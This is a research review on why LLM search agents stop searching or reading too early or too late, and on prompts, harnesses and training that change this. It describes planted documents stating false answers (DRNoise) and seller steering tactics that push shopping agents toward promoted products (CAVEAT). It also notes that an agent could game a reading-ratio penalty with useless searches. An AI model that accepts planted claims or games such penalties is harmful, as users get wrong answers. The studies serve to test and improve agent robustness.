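Singha Roy and colleagues ran a similar test on written reports. They gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents their original reports had cited, turned off web search, and had them write the reports again. In some versions of the test, they also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources and avoid unwarranted certainty. The table gives the share of conclusions with a smoothing score of 3 or more, where 3 means that an important qualification was missing and higher scores are worse.

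| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Providing the full text and adding the instructions helped much more together than either did alone. The model often can't determine which qualifications to include without the full text, and even when it has the text, it often omits them without the instructions. More cautious wording can't explain the whole effect, because the same instructions hardly helped Luna when it had only search results.

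The absolute percentages are probably too high. When GPT-5 scored a conclusion 3 or higher, a human annotator agreed that it deserved at least a 3 only 62% of the time. The differences between conditions are more reliable, since the same judge scored every condition.

An agent may also search more when it should read. In *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026), a study of question answering over a document collection, an agent with access to every tool used no reading tool on 74% of the questions. It searched 34% more than a system with a separate reading agent and found the right document slightly more often, but its answers scored 1.9 F1 points lower. Removing the reading agent from the other system lowered that system's score by 3.8 points overall and by 6.5 points on questions where the right document was the first search result.

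### Limits, unreadable files and choices

Agents sometimes leave a page unopened without choosing to. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) asked an agent to identify a scientific paper from a description. The agent could look inside a paper with a tool that returned up to three matching excerpts. Across 540 questions, the right paper appeared in the search results 476 times, but the agent looked inside it only 191 times. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never looked inside it in 47% of cases.

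The agent gave a wrong answer on 277 questions where it had seen the right paper listed but hadn't looked inside. In 167 of these cases, the run ended at a limit on tokens or turns, and the agent might have looked inside if it had been able to continue. But the limit doesn't fully explain these failures, because the agent always took at least one more action after the paper appeared and chose to do something else.

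The agent was right 65% of the time when it had looked inside the right paper and 3% of the time when it had only seen that paper listed. Much of this difference would exist even if the excerpts added nothing, because an agent usually looks inside a paper when it already suspects the paper is the right one.

Li and Zhao therefore also tried making the agent read. Whenever it was about to search again or answer without inspecting any of the latest results, the software made it inspect the highest-ranked paper it hadn't yet examined. The agent inspected papers 27% more often but got the same number of questions right, 133 of 540. It gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 others. Each version ran only once, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

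The tool itself can also fail. A PDF may contain only scanned images, a spreadsheet may not open, and an interactive chart may load its figures only when someone clicks on it. GPT-5 Pro's unopened Excel file of airport data, described earlier, is one example. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues had a model propose supporting pages for 1,142 questions, and for 137 of them (12%), at least one page could not be downloaded. Because the model invented some of the addresses, 12% is an upper limit on the share of questions affected by real pages that could not be downloaded automatically.

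Training an agent to read more won't help it open a broken file, but the agent still chooses what to do after the failure. It can look for the same data elsewhere, tell the user which file it couldn't read, or answer as if the file didn't matter.

### Accepting a page that looks like the answer

Agents can stop reading and searching once they find a page that states an answer directly. *DRNoise* tests this with 100 tasks, each in two versions. In the clean version, the searchable collection contains two sets of records that lead to the same right answer, though no single record states it. The noisy version adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

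In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. A vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records together show that this is Brindle Components. The added document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead. The agent can still refute the review, but it has to find the relevant records and combine them.

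The four strong models in the main test gave the planted wrong answer in the noisy version of 73–98% of the tasks they had answered correctly in the clean version. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches in the noisy version, down from 7.1 in the clean one. It retrieved at least one true record in every noisy run, but a complete set in only 16 of 100, compared with 45 in the clean version. The counts of complete sets understate how often it had enough information to answer, since it got 81 clean tasks right with only 45 complete sets.

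These agents had no tool for opening documents and received only snippets of 512 tokens, so they couldn't have read further into the false document. They could have searched for evidence against it. The stopping model from *DRNoise* shows how truncated text makes this harder. Suppose the agent needs *m* pieces of progress to refute the false answer. At each step it stops with probability *s*. If it continues, the next search makes progress with probability *p*. With no limit on searches, the probability that it reaches the refutation is

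[(1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)]^*m*

In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of stopping at each step and three steps to the refutation, the agent stopped too soon 27% of the time. If half of its searches make no progress, that rises to 45%. A snippet that cuts off just before the decisive line has this effect, because the agent learns nothing from it and gets another chance to stop.

In two of the three traces that *DRNoise* examines closely, the agent gave the false answer even though its search results had already included explicit evidence against it. But GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it didn't have to search. It got 91 of 100 tasks right when it was given all the records at once along with the false document, compared with 12 when it had to search for the records.

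Instructions helped here too. A general reminder to check the answer against the evidence raised the number of right answers from 12 to 28. A more specific prompt, with a warning that summaries might be wrong and an instruction to trust the underlying records, raised it to 67. But that prompt described the trap almost exactly, and developers seldom know in advance how a page will mislead an agent.

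GPT-5.4 often adopted the false answer even when it appeared to come from an anonymous forum post. It did so on 54% of the tasks it had got right in the clean version, compared with 84% when the apparent source was the trade review and 83% when it was an official audit report.

### The case for skimming

An agent can't read everything it finds, and most pages wouldn't be worth reading. Ten searches with five results each produce 50 documents. At the average document length in *BrowseComp-Plus*, their full text would total roughly 350,000 tokens, nearly three times the 128,000-token window that OpenAI allows for web search. The first 512 tokens of each would total about 26,000.

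Li and Zhao's experiment suggests that agents are also fairly good at choosing what to skip. When the software forced the agent to look inside a paper it had passed over, that paper was the right one 1.3% of the time, compared with 11% when the agent chose for itself. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's skill, because the agent could return to the same promising paper several times, but most of the papers it skipped were evidently not worth reading.

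Short previews help an agent choose which parts of a document to read. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) tested an agent that sees a list of document sections, each with a 25-token preview chosen to match the query. Without the previews, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, although the agent could still fetch the same sections. It made more calls to the model but didn't recover the lost accuracy.

*DeepXiv-SDK* (2026), which describes a tool for reading scientific papers one section at a time, reports better answers at lower cost than with full-text reading on 47 complex questions. The section-by-section system also used a different search tool, so the improvement may not come from the reading method.

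Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using either the full cited documents or only the passages that bore on the main claims. On an expert-written scoring guide, Luna's reports improved by 4.4 points with the passages and 4.1 with the full documents, and Sonnet 5's improved by 12.0 and 9.7. The passages took up a tenth to a fifth as much space as the full documents. But other agents had already gone through every document to find them, so the saving applies only to the writing, not to the whole process.

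Skimming is easier to justify for choosing pages than for relying on them. An agent may lose nothing by skipping a page it doesn't use, but if its answer rests on a page, a correction further down could make the answer wrong. Reading every cited page in full would still take a lot of tokens, about 117,000 for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. An agent could use fewer tokens by searching each cited page for evidence against the claim before using it. On the immunization page, searching for "revised" or "provisional" might be enough to find the 82%.

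## Controlled experiments on what makes agents stop

An agent may answer after its sixth search because of the evidence it has found, the number of searches it has made or a deadline, and its trace can look much the same in each case. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. The most detailed experiment gave agents a search tool designed to fail and had them search small closed collections rather than the open web. Their main failure was searching too much, but agents in a second experiment, set in simulated online shops, stopped too early. Two further studies tried to keep research agents working past their usual stopping point.

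### A search tool that fails on schedule

Zhang and colleagues gave agents 300 questions that each required two facts from Wikipedia. Every question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agents could search the collection, look up a keyword in an article, or answer. They could take at most eight actions per question, including the answer.

The software replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions' collections, which were almost always useless, on one of six schedules. The search tool worked throughout in one schedule and failed throughout in another. In three more, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, and in the last it failed from the third result on. An agent therefore had to tolerate a few bad results to avoid missing answers, but stop before wasting its whole budget on a tool that would not recover.

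After each result, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. They discarded the reply, so the question couldn't influence what the agent did next.

The agents recognized when a tool was failing. Every agent whose judgments the experimenters recorded called the tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them weren't dismissing everything, since four models called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it.

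But five of the seven agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, they answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 1 of 292, the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284.

Continuing to search rarely helped, and the three smallest models over-searched. For these models, answering after the fifth useless result gave a right answer 15–17% of the time. In practice, they nearly always kept searching, and they reached a right answer at most 7% of the time while making about 2.5 more tool calls.

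The scoring makes forced answers look better than they are, because it counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. When the tool is not working, the agent can only answer from memory. When the software forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer, it gave 114 right answers and up to 170 wrong ones. Those answers help users on balance only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.67 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For the small models, which were right about 16% of the time, the limit is 0.19. Someone who needs a country's immunization rate would often be better off being told that the search had failed.

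A failed web search also tends to return pages on the right topic, which are harder to dismiss than unrelated text. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing only the sentences containing the needed facts from pages. Four open models rated these pages useless 76–97% of the time. After five such ratings in a row, the models answered somewhat more often, on 5–21% of questions, but still usually kept searching.

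### Comparing stops at the same step

A high success rate doesn't show that an agent stops for good reasons. An agent that always answers on its last allowed action can score as well as one that answers when it stops finding new evidence.

Another possible test is whether an agent becomes more likely to answer as the number of useless results increases. When the tool fails from the start, that number rises with each step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would pass without reading anything. In a simulation, such an agent scored 0.50 on this test, slightly more than the 0.44 scored by an agent that stopped because it had received five useless results.

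Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs that had reached the same step. Their measure, the time-matched contrast, is

Δ = P(answer, given that the agent judged every result useless) − P(answer, given that it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful)

Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In the first run, the agent judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second result useful and the next three useless. An agent that responds to consecutive failures should be more likely to answer in the first run, which makes Δ positive. An agent that goes by the number of steps is equally likely to answer in both, so Δ is zero. If an agent tends to answer because it found something useful earlier, Δ is negative.

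The experimenters made this comparison after three, four, five and six results and pooled the differences. They left out the final action because an agent that answers there may be doing so only because it is its last chance. Even an agent that always stops after exactly five useless results has a Δ below 1 (0.38 in the simulation), since it continues in both cases after the third and fourth results.

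An agent that has found one of the two facts has a better reason to answer, so a negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault. To check this, Zhang and colleagues separately estimated the effects of earlier useful results and of the current run of useless ones. Each additional useless result changed the small models' probability of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01, compared with +0.15 to +0.17 when the software enforced a stop after five.

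Δ also can't distinguish an agent that would stop after seven useless results from one that would never stop if the budget runs out first. But when the experimenters allowed sixteen actions, Llama-3.1-8B still answered on only 16 of 300 questions with a dead tool, and Qwen3-8B on 13. A slightly short budget therefore doesn't explain why they kept going.

### What the prompts changed

The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that the agent could answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues added this and other information to see whether it would make the agents base their decision to stop on the evidence. The table gives results for two of the small models, with success averaged over the six schedules.

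| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, Δ | Qwen3-8B, right | Qwen3-8B, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26.3% | −0.02 | 44.8% | −0.06 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −0.19 | 42.3% | −0.32 |
| Permission and stated budget | 31.2% | −0.10 | 46.4% | −0.20 |
| Permission and stated stopping rule | 26.7% | +0.09 | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Permission, budget and price per call | 31.7% | −0.17 | 45.8% | −0.19 |
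| Running count of useless results | 26.6% | −0.14 | 42.6% | −0.15 |
| Rule enforced by the software | 32.8% | +0.37 | 47.4% | +0.33 |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop earlier. Its success rate rose from 0.7% to 20.0% when the tool never worked, but fell from 50.0% to 36.7% when the tool recovered after three failures, because the agent answered 55% of those questions before seeing any genuine result.

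Agents that stop this early often give up on a tool that would have recovered. If the first result in the experiment is useless, the tool is on one of four equally likely schedules, and it recovers in three of them. After three useless results from the start, the chance of recovery is still one in two. After four, it is zero. An agent given the schedules would keep trying until the fourth failure and then answer. The agents didn't have the schedules, so not every earlier stop should be called premature, but one bad result is weak evidence that a tool has failed for good.

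The small models tend to answer on their last action when they are given the budget, which makes some sense. This prompt set no penalty for searching, so an agent lost nothing by searching until it had one action left for its answer. An outcome reward with no search penalty favors the same behavior.

Penalizing each call is therefore a better test. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and subtracted 0.05 for each search, so continuing to query a dead tool lost points. The small models still gave 53–86% of their answers on the last allowed action when the tool was dead. Among the open models, only Qwen3-32B, with a Δ of +0.09, showed signs of basing its decision to stop on its own judgments.

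The stated rule was to stop and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Losing count doesn't explain this, because all three small models still had a negative Δ when the software wrote the agent's own judgment and running count into the conversation at every step.

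On 200 of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 51.8% of the time with the basic prompt, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the price stated. But the higher success rate with the price stated did not come with evidence-based stopping, because the model was about equally likely to answer at the same step whether the tool had failed from the start or only from the third result. For a developer who cares only about right answers within a known limit, the prompt with the price did better than the rule. The price itself may not explain the gain, because the same prompt also stated the budget and allowed the model to answer from memory, and those runs had a fix for formatting errors that had spoiled a few percent of the earlier runs.

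Reasoning made Qwen3-32B less likely to search too long but more likely to stop too early. With the basic prompt and a dead tool, it answered 11% of questions with its reasoning mode off and 97% with it on. When the tool recovered after two failures, turning on the reasoning mode raised the share of questions it answered before getting any genuine result from 2% to 47%, and also stating the budget raised that share to 77%. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, made both errors under a single prompt. With a dead tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%.

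Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to deciding on its own to stop based on the evidence. At a given step, it was more likely to answer if the tool had been failing for longer. However, it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

### Enforcing the stop

Under the enforced rule, the software removed the search and lookup actions once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, so the agent could only answer. Averaged over the six schedules, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. All four open models improved too. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested on only 100 questions. Its success rate with a dead tool rose from 40% to 51%, but its gain over all six schedules was too small to distinguish from chance.

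The rule reduced search, so extra effort can't explain the gain. The effect of good timing is harder to separate from the effect of making the agent answer at all. Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with a version that used random judgments, which marked results useless at the same rate as the agent. The agent's own judgments did better by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. But random judgments seldom come out useless five times in a row, so this version also forced fewer answers. After four or five failed results, Llama-3.1-8B had a 9% chance of answering with the random judgments and a 49% chance with its own. Forcing the same number of answers at random times would isolate the effect of timing better.

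A simple program that marked results as useless when they shared few words with the question did about as well as the agent, so the agent's judgment wasn't essential either.

A fixed limit on tool failures can also cause premature stopping. In tests where the tool recovered after five failures, a five-failure limit made the agent answer just before the tool started working again. Qwen3-8B's success rate in these tests fell from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. The limit worked well for tools that recover within three failures or not at all, but a developer would have to choose a different one for other tools.

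On the open web, an agent whose source has failed can usually try another. Zhang and colleagues recreated this situation by adding a second search tool that always worked, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the first tool was dead, Qwen3-32B had switched to the second by its fourth action on 95% of questions, and it answered 59.7% correctly. It may therefore have persisted in the main experiment partly because it had nowhere else to search. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by then on only 17% of questions and answered 5.0% correctly, but its success rate rose to 22.3% when the software disabled the dead tool after five useless results.

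### What a doubled budget bought

Zhang and colleagues also raised the budget from eight actions to sixteen and measured success with a tool that worked, one that never worked and one that recovered after two failures.

| Model and condition | Right, 8 actions | Right, 16 actions | Calls to a dead tool, 8 actions | Calls to a dead tool, 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, stated budget | 28.3% | 29.9% | 7.0 | 14.4 |
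| Llama-3.1-8B, enforced rule | 31.4% | 37.7% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated budget | 42.6% | 43.3% | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 43.3% | 44.2% | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated budget | 55.1% | 55.1% | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, enforced rule | 52.6% | 54.3% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Doubling the budget revealed a difference that success rates had not shown. The small models typically answered a dead-tool question at their last action, whether they were told they had eight or sixteen. With the larger budget, they made about twice as many calls to the dead tool but gained almost nothing. Under the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B typically answered at the sixth action with either budget.

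Success rates were flat, except that Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.3 points with the enforced rule. Most of this gain came from the two schedules on which the tool worked at least part of the time, so the agent seems to have used some of its extra actions well. But the rule doesn't explain the gain, because the same model improved by 5.7 points with the basic prompt.

A larger budget may still help on the open web, where more searches can reach pages the agent has never seen. In this experiment, each collection held only ten paragraphs, so an agent that hadn't found two facts among them after eight actions had little left to try. The experiment shows that some agents use a larger budget simply because they have it, so a developer who raises the limit should check whether the extra searches go to the questions that need them.

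### When a seller sets the order

The agents in *CAVEAT* failed in the opposite way. They bought products in nine simulated marketplaces. Each of the 52 requests listed hard requirements, such as a maximum price, and preferences, such as the lowest weight. Each catalog had about 70 products, and exactly one met every requirement and was the best on every preference, so the correct purchase was clear. No run reached the 250-step limit, so the agent chose when to stop in every run.

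Each marketplace came in two versions with the same products, facts and prices. The neutral version listed products in an order unrelated to the right choice. The steered version used eight common sales practices to promote randomly chosen products other than the right one. The practices included sponsored slots, biased rankings, prices that appeared in full only on the product page, discount labels and warnings of low stock. All the information was true, and the agent could still find the right product.

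Across five model families, agents bought the right product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered runs. They bought one of the six promoted products in 62.8% of steered runs, compared with 1.3% when the same products had no promotion.

The order and prominence of products affected the agent's choices most. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort chose correctly in all 60 neutral runs. Sponsored slots alone lowered its accuracy to 63.3%, and biased ranking alone lowered it to 75.0%, while stock warnings lowered it only to 98.3%. With all eight practices present, the agent chose correctly 51.7% of the time, so the practices worked largely through the same weakness.

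The order of products matters a lot to an agent that buys the first acceptable one. Suppose quality scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the agent accepts any product that scores at least 50. If the products are in random order, the agent looks at two on average, and the one it buys scores 75 on average. If the seller puts a product that scores exactly 50 at the top, the agent looks only at that one and buys it, even though it is the worst product the agent would accept.

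A higher standard would limit the damage. If each look takes effort worth 2 points, the reservation value is 80, as in the earlier example. When products are in random order, an agent with that standard looks at five on average and buys one that scores 90 on average, for a net result of 80. If a seller puts a product that scores 80 at the top, the agent buys it and nets 78. An agent with a standard of 50 loses much more when a seller puts a 50 at the top, since its net result falls from 71 to 48. A standard that is too low can therefore go unnoticed when products are in random order.

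The rule of taking the first product that meets the hard requirements doesn't fully describe the agents in *CAVEAT*. If ten products qualified, this rule would find the best one only a tenth of the time, yet the agents found it in most neutral runs, so they must have compared or sorted products there. Something about the steered version made them do this less or do it worse.

To isolate one cause, *CAVEAT* moved one inferior product from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The larger change was therefore in what agents did after seeing the product. They may have stopped comparing once they had an acceptable product, or they may have treated the sponsored slot as a recommendation. The experiment can't distinguish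 these explanations because the move changed both the product's position and its label.

There is clearer evidence of early stopping from a larger catalog of 2,112 products on 88 pages, where the right product was never on the first page. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found it in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs, all of which ended on the first page with a product that met the hard requirements. In the smaller store, by contrast, raising the reasoning effort from low to high had increased the same model's success in the steered version from 51.7% to 90.0%.

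Before the targeted tests, researchers looked for such patterns in the 200 runs mentioned earlier. One researcher read a sample, drew up a set of labels and applied them to every run, and a second checked the results. Successful agents searched more widely than those that failed, but early stopping wasn't the only problem. In 23 runs, the agent found the right product and then rejected it because it had misread or forgotten a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price the user would pay.

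Delayed prices can cause the same error when an agent reads shallowly. When search results showed the price of a basic version and only the product page gave the price of the version the user wanted, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the one with the delayed price. Reading the product page carefully could have corrected this, but opening more search results wouldn't have.

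### More steps or better-placed steps

*CAVEAT* then tried to correct these failures without changing the model. Its harness first has the agent write down the user's requirements and preferences, which stay fixed for the rest of the run. It also offers a checking tool the agent can call before buying. To pass the check, the agent must show that it has covered the available products, for example by quoting the total number of results, and that no missing fact could change the choice.

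Any intervention that makes an agent work longer might raise its score, so *CAVEAT* compared the harness with a prompt that gave similar advice. The agent with the prompt took 1.9 times as many steps as the ordinary agent, and the agent with the harness took 2.3 times as many.

| Steered version | Ordinary agent | With advice in the prompt | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General store, GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
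| Large catalog, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The prompt nearly doubled the number of steps but recovered only a small part of the loss. The harness added somewhat more steps than the prompt and recovered much more. This comparison is the best evidence in these experiments that extra search alone isn't enough. In the large catalog, the checking tool alone raised success to 66.7% (10 of 15 runs), compared with 6.7% (1 of 15) for the written requirements alone. These samples are small, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

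The harness improved the timing of stops in a market where stopping early led to worse results, but it is less clear whether the agent learned to tell when more search was necessary. An agent required to cover everything can ignore the evidence as much as one that habitually stops on page one. In the neutral general store, GPT-5.6 Sol was already right every time, so the same harness could only have added steps.

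It would also be difficult to apply to open web research. A store can display "2,112 results", and the agent can check its coverage against that number. Someone collecting countries for the vaccination study could similarly check against the World Bank's finite list. A question such as which treatments look promising for a disease has no complete list or known total to check against.

The model must also be able to follow the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, never chose correctly in the steered general store without the harness and chose correctly in only 4.2% of runs with it.

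### Criteria written before the search

A developer can instead have the agent decide in advance what a complete answer requires. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reports that help salespeople prepare for meetings with a company. The system divides a report into separate research steps, and the agent for each step begins by listing what it must find. For a step on how a customer is organized, the list might include the relevant teams, key roles, who reports to whom and who makes decisions. The agent searches until it has met these criteria.

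When an agent satisfices with an explicit standard, writing the standard down before it sees any results makes it harder to settle for whatever it happens to find, which is a risk if it sets the standard afterward.

The reports covered ten companies. Choubey and colleagues scored each report against 124 questions that a salesperson might need answered, and counted an answer as strong if it scored at least 4 out of 5. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

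| Version | Strong answers | Tool calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.1% | 417 | 47 |
| Without completion criteria | 73.7% | 288 | 43 |
| One step at a time, with all earlier results in view | 76.4% | 480 | 222 |

The completion criteria raised the share of strong answers by 8.4 percentage points, or about ten questions per report, but also led to 45% more tool calls. If the calls are averages per report, each additional strong answer took about 12 calls, compared with about three per strong answer without the criteria. We would expect searches to become less productive once an agent has found the easy facts. The extra searches may still be worthwhile, since a missing fact could embarrass a salesperson in a meeting.

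Choubey and colleagues conclude that the criteria reduce premature stopping. The agents stopped later and produced better reports, but the study had no version that made 417 calls without the criteria, so an agent told simply to search 45% longer might have done as well. The closest check is the version that worked through one step at a time. It made 480 calls but produced fewer strong answers than the full system, so the number of calls doesn't determine quality by itself. But this version differed from the full system in what information each step received, not in how the agent decided to stop.

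A better test would give both versions the same total number of calls. If the criteria help the agent stop at the right time, it should make fewer calls on sections where it finds the facts quickly and more where they are scarce. The average number of calls can't show whether that happened.

Fixed criteria can also make an agent search too long. A private company may never have published its reporting lines, and an agent that must find them could keep searching long after it has almost no chance of success. Simon's decision-maker would lower the standard after repeated failures. An agent could do the same by recording that the information seems to be unavailable, and the salesperson would then also know what to ask.

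### Reopening a run after the agent has stopped

An instruction has no effect once the agent has ended its run, so Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, placed a separate program outside the agent. When the agent appears to have finished, the program sends a summary of the agent's work to another language model, which judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the program can make the agent continue.

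The agent's task was to improve a computer model of wildfires, so it searched among formulas rather than web pages. With an ordinary prompt, it tended to settle on the first formula it could defend and write its report after one shallow pass. When the prompt included an extra paragraph encouraging it to borrow ideas from other fields, the agent tried different formulas first but still stopped after one pass.

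Srinivasan and Paragiri describe two runs in which the outside program kept the agent from stopping. In one, the program made the agent try untried combinations, and the agent ended up keeping the formula it had started with. In the other, the agent tried to finish with a formula whose improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, and the program required more work first.

Both runs show that an outside check can make an agent keep searching after it has decided to stop. Two examples are too few to estimate how often the check succeeds or how often it would interrupt a sensible stop, so they don't establish that it improves the timing. In the first run, none of the untried combinations beat the original formula, but testing them was still worthwhile if they had a reasonable chance of doing so.

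The program succeeded most clearly at choosing between results, not at prolonging the search. Two formulas had nearly identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The higher-scoring formula lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004. The judge rejected the higher-scoring formula, and the run accepted the other. The same kind of check could help a web agent whose answer looks good overall but fails on one part of the request.

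The judge in this system ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as the agent. It had a separate view of the work and no report of its own to finish, which may be enough to catch a known flaw that the agent ignored. It is less likely to catch a flaw that neither can recognize.

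## Training agents to stop at the right point

An outside program can reopen a run that ended too soon, but it needs a second model to judge the run every time. Training might instead teach the agent to stop at a better point. Developers have tried longer practice runs, penalties for searching, and examples of good and bad stops. Most of these experiments used small models and questions with one short answer, and they measured unnecessary searches more carefully than needed searches the agent didn't make.

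### Longer practice runs

An agent can't learn the value of a twelfth search if every practice run ends by the tenth. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, pointed out that developers of open search agents often set limits of ten turns or fewer. Search-R1, discussed earlier, was trained with a limit of about four. Short limits were convenient because the training system processed runs in batches, and one long run could delay the rest of its batch.

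Gao and colleagues built a system that avoids this delay and raised the limit to 128 turns. Some practice runs then included more than 100 tool calls. Training raised their 32-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 43.7% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 28.7% to 51.1% on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of difficult web research questions.

The longer limit may not explain all of that gain, because the training questions were also unusually hard. The team kept 16,000 of 304,000 existing questions, dropping any that a trained model never got right, got right at least half the time, or could answer with at most one search turn. They also wrote new questions and made their details vaguer, for example replacing "Catskill Mountain Railroad" with "a historic mountain railway". An agent trained on such questions rarely gets one that a single search can answer, so it may learn to keep searching whatever the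 question.

In one GAIA run, the agent found the right answer, "mice", and then took several more turns to verify its earlier conclusions. Gao and colleagues consider this checking a strength, though the same turns could count as waste under the reward in *SAAS*.

### What a search penalty buys

When *SAAS* trained an agent with an outcome reward alone, the share of runs without any search fell to almost zero within 50 training steps. A fixed penalty for searching sharply reduced the number of searches, which probably explains most of the loss of accuracy described earlier.

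The reward in *SAAS* therefore depends on the model's attempts at the question with search switched off and on. Let *N* be the number of searches in a run and α the charge for each. The score for a fully correct answer is then

- 1 − α*N*, if at least two attempts without search were right
- 1 − α max(0, *N* − *N*min), if only attempts with search were right, where *N*min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt
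- 1, in all other cases

There is no charge for searching if the answer isn't fully correct.

Suppose three correct attempts at a question that needs search used two, three and five searches. Their penalties are 0, α and 3α. But if a fourth attempt guessed correctly after one search, *N*min falls to 1, and the attempt with two searches loses α even if no attempt found real evidence with fewer. Lucky guesses can also make a question look as if it needs no search. When *SAAS* required only one correct attempt without search, instead of two, to classify a question this way, average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.1%, while searches fell only from 1.13 to 1.05 per question.

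The table compares the resulting agent with three other trained agents on seven sets of short questions. All were built on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of the 7B agents' searches that came after they had enough evidence.

| Training method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches | Redundant searches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 18.9% |
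| StepSearch | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% | 1.69 | 24.3% |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 | 6.3% |

Search-R1's reward depends on the final answer, while StepSearch and HiPRAG add training signals meant to reduce wasteful searching. Both still searched more than Search-R1, so a penalty in the reward does not guarantee that a method will search less than another.

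With the smaller model, SAAS was the most accurate and ran the fewest searches. With the larger one, HiPRAG was 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS and ran 1.22 more searches per question. If a search costs one cent, those extra searches are worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than about $1.11 from a wrong answer. Whether the searches SAAS skips are wasteful or useful therefore depends on how much a wrong answer would cost the user.

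SAAS also did much worse than HiPRAG on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, which the averages don't show. It scored 43.6% and 47.8% there with the two models, compared with 52.5% and 56.0% for HiPRAG, and ran only about 0.7 searches per question. The methods differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if SAAS sometimes stopped too soon. *SAAS* measures unnecessary searches in two ways but does not measure answers given on insufficient evidence, so premature stopping shows up only as lower accuracy.

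*SAAS* also normally delays the penalty. When the penalty applied from the start, the smaller agent ran 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, and its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

Developers can also charge for reading. *SearchMaster* (2026) describes an agent that reopened documents it had already seen, which made its runs long but shallow. Its penalty depends on *r*, the number of page openings divided by the number of searches. The penalty is zero up to a ratio α, reaches its maximum at a ratio β, and in between is proportional to

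(*r* − α) / (β − α)

Penalizing a high ratio of pages opened to searches still lets an agent read many documents if it also searches a lot. But an agent can lower the ratio with useless searches. For example, an agent that has run 4 searches and opened 12 pages has a ratio of 3, and 4 more searches would halve it. The penalty also wouldn't help agents like Liu and Zhu's, which already opened very few pages.

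### When more searching makes answers worse

Even without a charge for searching, an agent has reason to stop, because more searching can make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) let OpenAI's o4-mini run up to 19 searches on answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The model's accuracy on answerable questions leveled off at about seven searches. On unanswerable questions, it became less likely to decline to answer as the search limit rose. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correctly declining to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

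This was an evaluation rather than a training experiment, but it exposes a problem with training only on questions that have answers. An agent trained this way never practices ending a search by concluding that the answer isn't known, so it may learn to treat every search without an answer as unfinished.

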